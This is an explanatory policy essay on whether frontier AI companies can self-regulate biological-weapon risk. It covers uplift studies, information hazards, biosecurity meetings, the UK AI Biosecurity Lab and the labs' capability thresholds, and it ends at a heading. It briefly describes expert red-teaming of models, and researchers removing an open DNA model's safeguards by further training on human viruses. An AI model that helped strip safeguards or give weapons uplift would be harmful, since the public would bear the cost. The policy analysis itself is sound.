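# Biorisk summits and industry self-regulation of frontier AI: the case for and against labs setting their own safety rules

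## What self-regulation means, and why biological risk tests it

So far, AI companies have mostly written their own rules for whether they may release a model able to help with a biological weapon. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), for example, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach a level of biological skill it calls "High". OpenAI itself defined a High model as one that could give meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training, enabling that person to create a biological or chemical threat. Before a release, a group of the company's managers assesses the remaining risk and advises its leaders, who make the decision and are overseen by a board committee. OpenAI also consulted outside biologists and government laboratories as advisers and testers.

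Self-regulation usually means that companies, alone or as a group, write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct. People disagree about whether it can handle a danger like biological risk, and they often misunderstand each other because several of the terms have more than one meaning.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for government oversight of such companies, states that "only a few" can carry out training runs on that scale, and puts the number of runs at one or two a year. The small number of companies matters for self-regulation. In *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the British government, McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) found that peer pressure is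 most likely to draw firms into voluntary schemes where the industry is small, fairly uniform and closely connected.

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines biorisk broadly, as the chance that an accident, or inadvertent or deliberate misuse of the life sciences, harms people, animals, plants or the environment. Specialists divide prevention into biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research, and biosecurity, which deals with the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquiring or releasing of harmful agents (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Arguments about frontier AI are mostly about biosecurity, and about models making mass harm easier to cause.

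Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other available resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes uplift studies as comparing people who have access to a model with a baseline such as internet access alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure using the internet, and 15 of another 100 finish it using the internet and a model. The uplift is five percentage points in absolute terms, or 50 per cent relative to the internet-only group. Someone must still decide how much uplift is too much, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk alongside uplift studies.

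Uplift also depends on who receives it. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, a lone attacker mainly gains information and troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the same information into practice. A state programme starts from a high level, so it may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement used by specialists could matter more in absolute terms.

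*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Because the information must be true, a weapon recipe that fails is not an information hazard, and a test that establishes whether a model's advice is correct can itself create one.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model. It loses those powers once the files are public, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, Chan and colleagues report, and the resulting model had a modest ability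 to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The frontier labs' rules do not cover specialised tools of this kind. One survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### From company policy to statute

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, classified regulatory arrangements by how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force the rules have. In AI, rules made with more government involvement mostly have more legal force, so a single scale is enough. Promises to a government fit that scale poorly because they involve the state closely but have almost no legal force.

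| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | Its staff and board, with any testers it invites | The company; customers and staff can also leave |
| Industry code | Companies together, often through an association | The association, or a body it funds | Fellow members, by criticism or expulsion |
| Promise to government | Companies and officials, in negotiation | Whoever the text names, which may be the company | No court; officials can complain or threaten a law |
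| Co-regulation | Companies write much of it and a public body approves it | The public body, or auditors who answer to it | The public body, with legal powers |
| Statute with penalties | A legislature, with detail from a regulator | The regulator | The regulator and the courts |

Lawyers would quibble with the top row. Ogus points out that in legal usage the "self" in self-regulation normally means a group that constrains its members, and that a firm's internal standards have no legal significance. People who write about AI usually count company policies anyway. In the United States, at least, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about its AI, so a company that plainly ignores its published safety policy might be exposed to such action. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites cases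 the agency has already brought over unsubstantiated claims.

British advertising has a working industry code. The Advertising Standards Authority has no statutory powers and is funded by an industry levy, yet it investigates complaints and rules on whether advertisements break the code. The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of developers. How much such a body can do depends heavily on whether it includes an independent checker. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four arrangements. But its definition covers only schemes whose participants set the standards and enforce them through reputation, contracts and peer pressure. The study acknowledges that adding accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise some of the worst ratings, so the low ranking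 owes a fair amount to how narrowly it defines self-regulation.

AI companies have made a growing number of promises to government. The best known is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Such promises often carry weight because the state may pass a law if the industry does not improve. Scholars call this threat, whether open or unspoken, the "shadow of authority", and McEntaggart and colleagues found that it can move firms to set up self-regulation schemes and tighten them. A government may also examine models before release, by agreement with the companies. BBB National Programs, which has an interest here because it runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, argues that such a review is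 not accountability, because officials and companies exchange information but nobody has to measure the company's conduct against a standard.

Co-regulation takes many forms. A familiar example is the medical profession in Britain. Doctors partly run the General Medical Council, which sets standards for training and investigates patients' concerns, and since 2012 every doctor has had to pass a check every five years to keep a licence. In AI, the main example is the European Union's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act relies on codes of practice and technical standards that industry helps to write, while public authorities handle enforcement. A full statutory regime would go further. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models.

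### Why biology is the hard case

Many companies set their own quality standards without controversy. According to Ogus, such standards need no legal force when suppliers compete, customers know enough to judge what they buy, and the product does not harm people outside the sale. Biological risk makes the last two conditions harder to meet, and it also makes safety rules unusually hard to write.

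Dual use makes such a rule difficult to write. WHO uses the term for knowledge, methods and products of peaceful research that somebody could turn to harmful ends, and it reserves "dual-use research of concern" for work that needs little or no modification to do harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which viral variants would escape immunity, information that both a vaccine designer and an attacker would need. Chan and colleagues describe a starker case in chemistry, in which researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed its objective so that it sought toxicity instead of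 avoiding it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

No rule can therefore block only the harmful part of this knowledge, so companies block broadly. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model that the company considers safer, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI trains its public models to discuss virology or genetic engineering at a high level but withhold actionable steps. These restrictions also hinder legitimate researchers, so the large labs have built trusted access programmes that give vetted users capabilities the public does not get. Companies have no ready-made method for striking this balance, because there is still no international standard for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

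Biological risk is also hard for outsiders to assess. Researchers who study how far a model helps with weapons, or who publish their findings, may unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and much of the data on state programmes is classified. "You can't test biology end to end", Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told the Financial Times, because nobody can run a trial in which a person builds a bioweapon. OpenAI admits that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and it sensibly withholds details that might help people get around its safeguards. But while an independent laboratory can repeat a car maker's crash test, someone reading a summary of a bioweapons evaluation cannot tell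 whether a detail was withheld for public safety or because it is embarrassing. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same newspaper report that scientists have reached no consensus on how large the risk is.

A contagious pathogen spreads beyond the customer who misused the model to people who had no part in the sale, including those in other countries. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost because whoever makes the decision does not bear it. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn of potentially catastrophic risks to the United States and its allies as abilities once confined to state programmes reach new actors.

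A hypothetical example shows how an external cost affects a decision about safeguards, though nobody knows the real numbers. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $100 million. The company's expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt and the remaining victims go unpaid. A safeguard that costs $20 million and removes the risk completely would leave society $80 million better off but the company $15 million worse off, so a manager who looked only at the accounts would turn it down.

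The same calculation can be reversed to find how likely a disaster must be to justify the safeguard. At a price of $20 million, the safeguard is worth buying for society once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 50,000, but for the company only once it exceeds 1 in 2,500. Between those two probabilities, their interests conflict. Today's tests seem unlikely to measure such small probabilities precisely, so a company could be well within that range and sincerely believe it was not.

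The example leaves out several reasons for a company to spend more on safety. A company known for carelessness can lose customers even if no disaster occurs. Some of the people who run and staff the labs care about preventing deaths, not only about the company's losses, and can refuse to release a model, or resign. Managers may also fear that even a near miss would bring laws far more expensive than the safeguard. These pressures should raise spending towards the level that would be best for society, though how far they do so is an empirical question. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but each firm still has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of that cost. The example also omits benefits that a company cannot charge for, such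 as those of a model that speeds up a vaccine, so a safeguard that hinders researchers has an external cost too.

The main companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the six signatories of the September accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. The signatories have agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Specialist firms such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio evaluate models for developers. The public bodies that OpenAI names as partners in its biological work are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The FTC polices deceptive claims in the United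 States, public authorities in Europe enforce the AI Act, and WHO issues voluntary guidance on dual-use research for governments and companies.

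## Biosecurity meetings between AI developers, scientists and governments

AI developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do, but they may need weapons specialists to judge whether it is dangerous. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, give this as a reason for a standing forum between the two groups. A meeting between them can produce a shared description of the threat, a method for testing models, a research partnership, a promise about how companies will behave, or nothing that outsiders can see. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise or repeat a published test, but a partnership may commit the company to little more than supplying its product.

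### Asilomar, 1975

The usual model for such meetings is the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they had met to discuss them. Nobody could enforce this pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

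The roughly 150 people at Asilomar agreed to restart most of the work under precautions matched to its estimated danger. They defined four levels of containment, ranging from ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory to an isolated facility with air locks and reduced air pressure. They also wanted riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They temporarily ruled out a few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens.

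In June 1976, about sixteen months after the meeting, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules scientists had drafted for themselves into guidelines. NIH funded much of the research, and an institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to comply. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

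Critics objected that the scientists had chosen both the questions and the guests. The organisers worked in the field, most of the people they invited were molecular biologists, and the agenda concentrated on laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Journalists attended, but the wider public had no say, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel accepted the NIH guidelines with some additions, which suggests that the scientists' technical judgement was better than the process they used to reach it.

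Frontier AI developers do not live on public grants, so an agreement among them has no funder like NIH behind it.

### OpenAI's biodefense summit

In a June 2025 post, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach its "High" level in biology and announced a biodefense summit for July. It planned to invite "a select group" of researchers from government and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They would discuss how others might misuse biological research, compare their progress, and look at how OpenAI's models could speed up their work. The stated goals were to build closer partnerships with the United States and allied governments and to better understand what AI could do for biodefense, from countermeasures to new therapies. The goals did not include reviewing OpenAI's own safety rules, but this may mean little, because the company says it had already consulted outside specialists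 on its threat model and tests.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of participants, minutes or any commitments from the summit. The only account by an outside body seems to be one sentence from Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Her article *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* says the guests explored biodefence uses of OpenAI's models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. She approved of the summit and thought other developers could build on it. Her wording suggests that the guests spent more time on biodefence than on misuse, but one sentence in an article about a product is weak evidence.

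In the same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and carry out long tasks, and for the first time treated a model as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had forecast this step in a June post, before the summit, and had described most of the accompanying safeguards there, so the decision is not good evidence that the summit made the company more cautious.

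OpenAI's later biodefence work fits the summit's goals more closely. In May 2026 the company launched a programme that gives vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, and opened the model to selected US and allied government teams. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, among the institutions working with the model. A month later, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) added a five-part plan covering access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, preparedness, and the measurement of risks and benefits. OpenAI promises in the plan to keep supporting independent evaluations but gives no dates or quantities for them.

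Neither publication mentions the summit, even though the May announcement recounts OpenAI's biological safety work since July 2025. It is unclear from the public record whether the summit introduced the company to some of these partners or whether they would have worked together anyway.

### Meetings that companies did not host

Other organisations held at least four comparable exercises in 2025 and 2026. These organisations published much more about their exercises and disagreed about the threat.

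The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, brought over 50 academics, officials and industry experts to Washington in June 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) states that general-purpose models may lower barriers for a wider range of people, while specialised biological tools may expand what experts can attempt. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, a standing group of biosecurity and AI specialists, reached a similar view in July 2025. Its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warns that AI could help somebody design a pathogen worse than anything in nature, possibly within a few years if safeguards do not improve. The signatories include Anjali Gopal, an Anthropic employee, and the microbiologist David Relman, who sees no scientific consensus on the size of the risk. Relman's two positions are compatible because the statement predicts lower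 barriers but does not estimate by how much.

Participants at a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore were less worried about terrorists, according to *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that most terrorist groups want dramatic attacks that everyone can trace to them, and a disease outbreak is slow and hard to attribute. Apocalyptic groups may want mass death for its own sake, but they tend to be too few and too small to develop a weapon. AI can help with parts of the work, but an attacker must still store, transport and disperse the agent. The summary is not entirely consistent, because its opening list of takeaways states that technical barriers "seem low" and that the near absence of biological attacks has no good explanation.

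This disagreement matters to a company writing a safety rule. If a lack of capability holds attackers back, a model that teaches novices removes an important barrier. If the main barrier is that capable groups do not want such weapons, the same model adds less risk, although it would still matter to the rare group that wants them. The Livermore meeting drew on military and policy specialists who think about intent, while the FAS discussion put more weight on what models can do. A developer that attended only one of these meetings could come away with a different threat model depending on which one it attended.

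FAS came closest to proposing something a developer or government could use in testing. Participants in its roundtable thought weak evidence was the main obstacle to reducing risk, and one pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. In its report, published seven months after the roundtable, FAS therefore suggested a rapid evaluation service to measure uplift and track how it changes.

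In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts, including people from the AI industry, to Asilomar to discuss weapons, which had not been the subject of the 1975 conference there. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles. Under the one addressed directly to developers, they should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these lower practical barriers to weapons, and support stronger oversight as risks grow. It sets no threshold at which a developer should hold a model back. Two companies could therefore both endorse the principles and make opposite decisions about the same model, whereas the 1975 conference told biologists which precautions a given experiment required.

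| Convener and date | Who could attend | Public record | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and fellow scientists, Asilomar, 1975 | Invited scientists, mainly molecular biologists, with some lawyers and journalists | Published statement | Containment levels | NIH guidelines in 1976 |
| FAS and the Future of Life Institute, June 2025 | Over 50 academic, industry and government experts | Report with background papers | Findings and policy options | Plan for a global summit in spring 2026 |
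| OpenAI, July 2025 | "Select group" of government researchers and NGOs | Announcement and one outside sentence; no known guest list or minutes | Unknown | Biodefence programmes in 2026, with no stated link |
| NTI's forum, statement of July 2025 | Members from industry, science and policy | Signed statement and partial member list | Shared description of the threat | Working groups and regular reviews of new AI tools |
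| Lawrence Livermore, March 2026 | Policy, military, academic and technical specialists | Summary without speakers' names | Takeaways on threats and US policy | No binding next step |
| James Martin Center, Asilomar, April 2026 | More than 100 experts, including AI industry staff | Principles and an essay by the organisers | Seven principles | A continuing "Asilomar Process" |

None of the four recent meetings outside OpenAI seems to have produced a promise by an AI company. Their organisers were careful about whom they spoke for. The signatories of NTI's statement list their employers for identification only, FAS attributes its policy options to itself, and the secretariat of the 2026 Asilomar meeting adopted the principles in its own name. A company can therefore send staff to all of these meetings without committing to follow their recommendations.

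Biology has been a smaller subject at governments' own series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union named biotechnology as an area of special concern. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to manage severe risks, including biological ones, as Time notes. At the Paris summit in February 2025, biology was discussed mainly at an official side event that NTI organised with RAND. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* summarises that discussion between developers, officials and biosecurity experts. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on the benefits of AI and access to it, and does not seem to have added a specific commitment on biological risk.

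### Does secrecy protect the public or the host?

The usual defence of closed meetings is that open discussion would create information hazards. This is persuasive for some of what people say there. A veteran of a weapons programme might explain where it got stuck, or a company might show which laboratory problems its unreleased model solves well, and either could help an attacker. People may also speak more frankly, including about their own employers' mistakes, when nobody will quote them.

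But this does not explain why a host would publish nothing. Livermore is a nuclear weapons laboratory, and its guests discussed which countries probably hold biological weapons, yet it released a long unclassified summary that names no speakers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) also published each panel's questions and a reading list, so outsiders can examine how the organisers framed the debate. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, members of the forum decide whether to appear on its public list. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, went further and held a public meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026), published a month later, made AI one of the group's technology priorities.

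At the FAS roundtable, several participants suggested publishing findings in general terms and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. In its 2026 plan, OpenAI similarly commits to sharing high-level findings where this creates no information hazard. By that standard, it could have published a summary of its summit, with the agenda and the names of guests who agreed to be named. However, under the plan, OpenAI decides what counts as a hazard.

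The opposing claim is that closed meetings let companies set the agenda. OpenAI's summit fits this description fairly well. OpenAI sells AI models, part of the announced programme was about how those models could help the guests, and the visible work since then has largely consisted of supplying them to laboratories and governments. But the guests may have wanted this help, since a vaccine researcher has good reason to ask for a better research tool. Without a record of the meeting, neither critics nor OpenAI can show whether the company steered the discussion.

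Independent conveners have agendas too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, funded the FAS roundtable, and one of its staff wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. Livermore's workshop ended with a call for the optimists' confidence to guide policy. By May 2026, two months later, Livermore was collaborating with OpenAI. There is no evidence that either connection changed what people concluded. The organisations disclosed both connections, so readers can take them into account.

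The organisers of the 1975 conference had at least as strong an interest in the outcome, because they wanted to resume their own experiments. The damage was limited because they published their conclusions and a public agency then had to write and defend the guidelines. That last step is becoming harder in the United States. Buchanan and colleagues report that the government has stood down several biosecurity bodies, including the White House office that coordinated the work, and that partnerships with companies are now seen as the key feature of the national response.

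### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work permanently with AI companies. The lab has £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will start by developing ways to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Its partners include the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science.

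The companies' support is in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and seek to provide access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute biological AI models and expertise. The headline sum probably overstates what the gifts cost the donors. If supplying £1 of credit cost a company 40p (an invented figure), a £100 million gift would cost it £40 million. Credits also cannot pay salaries, so the lab will depend on public and philanthropic money for much of its ordinary spending.

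The lab arguably has a conflict of interest, because it is meant to study biological risks that AI makes worse and its largest outside supporters build that AI. Staff who find that a donor's model helps attackers may hesitate to publish, or may study something else. They may also build their systems around the donated models and find it expensive to switch once the credits run out. OpenAI's biodefence plan lets the company narrow or revoke trusted access. It needs that power to stop misuse, but a lab that relies on the access will know it could lose it. People also move between government and AI companies. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report whose headline gives euros instead of pounds, quotes Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, welcoming the project on behalf of Anthropic.

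Supporters can answer that the lab's first tasks do not include judging its donors' products. That job belongs to Britain's AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package, as Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. The lab also needs the biological capabilities that developers withhold from the public, and money alone may not buy them. If AI raises the risk of an outbreak, it seems fair for the companies that profit from AI to pay part of the cost of defence. Using more than one supplier should make the lab less dependent on any single company.

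The supporters have the better argument, given the announced remit. A lab that develops vaccines and detection systems can accept donated tools much as a hospital accepts donated scanners. That would change if ministers asked the lab whether a donor's model was safe to release or what rules its donors should follow.

The lab's governance will determine how well it could resist pressure in that case. The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and the third sector, and has promised more detail on the committee. The announcement contains no rule on who appoints the lab's directors, whether donors may see findings before publication, or what happens if a donor withdraws. A guarantee that no donor can veto a finding, or cut off access because of one, would remove much of the objection.

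## How a company's own safety rules work, from threshold to release

A safety framework is a company's promise to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing a model that turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies have since revised all three documents, which cover biology alongside other dangers such as cyberattacks.

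The steps overlap and differ a little between companies, but for biology they run roughly like this:

| Step | What the company does | What it decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat description | Sets out who might misuse a model, and how | Which attackers and weapons to plan for |
| Capability threshold | Names the ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Where the line lies and when to redraw it |
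| Tests | Examines versions of the model during and after training | Which tests to run and which outsiders to invite |
| Finding | Judges the model below the line, over it, or too close to tell | How much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards |
| Safeguards | Adds filters, limits on access and security | How strong they must be |
| Internal review | Has staff challenge the case for release | Who reviews it and how much they see |
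| Release decision | Approves, limits or delays the model | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | Watches for misuse and repairs weaknesses | What to investigate and what to disclose |

The frameworks give no outsider the power to overrule the company on anything in the last column. Some laws now require large developers to have a framework, but the developers still write their own.

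The choice of tests shows how wide this discretion can be. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, set it long virology tasks, and checked whether it could help a buyer evade the screening of DNA orders. The report that accompanied the model, Anthropic's *System card* (2025), also covers expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. No rule required these particular tests. Anthropic's board used to approve the tests in advance, but the company dropped that requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Since then, staff have had to argue from whatever evidence they think best. They can use a better test as soon as they have one, but they can also choose the tests after seeing how a model behaves.

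### Where each company draws the line

The table gives the biological thresholds in shortened form. "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards at Anthropic. Under the company's older rules, a separate threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons triggered these safeguards.

| Threshold and version | The model can... | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release |
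| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering and synthesis cycle without a human | The same, and safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, older CBRN threshold (October 2024 to February 2026) | meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or deploy a CBRN weapon | ASL-3 safeguards before release |
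| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | The same protections over a wider range of biology, and policy advice to governments |
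| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025) | give attackers with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | An internal body must find the case for safety adequate before general release |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a lower threshold for models that help novices make known weapons and a higher one for models that help make new weapons. Google DeepMind has one threshold, expressed as expected harm, so its staff must estimate how many attackers would try, how often they would succeed, and how much the model helps each of them.

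Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them. If 100,000 people with basic training tried, 10 would succeed under the first reading and all 100,000 under the second. OpenAI can choose any reading in between without breaking its own rule.

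The companies have been more precise about what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while for CB-2 Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a company from overlooking small increases that accumulate. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, a company that compared each model only with the one before might call every increase small, although the total would be ten points.

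CB-2 is the most detailed of these definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The model would let this team design a new agent, check that it works, formulate it and spread it without the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, it would otherwise have to recruit.

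Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, reports that the previous version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the new test looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a top specialist. Anthropic soon found that its next leading model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader could reasonably think that such a model met the earlier test.

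### ChatGPT agent and the cost of not knowing

A company that sets a threshold must also decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise required ASL-3 safeguards. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release the model. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the relevant uplift, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

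Two months later OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High despite inconclusive evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that classification required the company to reduce the associated risks sufficiently before release. OpenAI trained the model to withhold dangerous details, monitored conversations about biology and acted against suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's caution was real, but it came at a convenient time, because the company had expected the High label and the decision did not stop the launch. A "cannot rule out" finding burdens a company more if its safeguards are not ready, or if the finding concerns the Critical level, where obligations begin during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks, so it has been willing to apply the principle when more was at stake. But if its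 leaders had decided in July 2025 that the biological evidence was too weak for a High label, nobody outside the company could have used the framework to impose one.

### Claude Opus 5.5, over one line and short of the next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after testing the underlying model without the safeguards it adds to its products. Anthropic (2026) summarises the results on its Transparency Hub, a public collection of reports on its models.

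Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, the CB-1 threshold, because it was broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated the same way. This is weaker than a finding that the model reached CB-1. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passed the threshold.

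For CB-2, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, and the experts who red-teamed it found the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for a scarce specialist.

The first weakness supports this conclusion well, because CB-2 is about new weapons. The errors support it less, because Anthropic's definition assumes a capable team, which might catch some mistakes that a novice would miss, though a doctorate in one branch of biology does not make someone an expert in another. How much the errors matter therefore depends largely on how closely the people in the tests resembled a real team. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an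 outside assessment of the published evidence, found that most of the earlier decision rested on human red-teaming of this kind. Outsiders can repeat an automated test if they have the questions and the model, but they are much less likely to be able to repeat an expert's confidential sessions.

Anthropic went beyond the CB-1 safeguards for Opus 5.5 by adding the wider biology restrictions already in place for Claude Fable 5. These restrictions limit access to dual-use research. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model that Anthropic also treats as CB-1, has only the narrower filters. In practice, Anthropic is using a level between CB-1 and CB-2 that its policy does not define.

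The wider restrictions also look much like the protections Anthropic plans for CB-2, which are ASL-3 safeguards over a larger range of uses. Whether Opus 5.5 fell just below or just above CB-2 may therefore have made little difference to an ordinary user. Adding restrictions to a borderline model is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what will cause Anthropic to do it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies define intermediate warning levels before testing, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning about the results.

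### Who signs off

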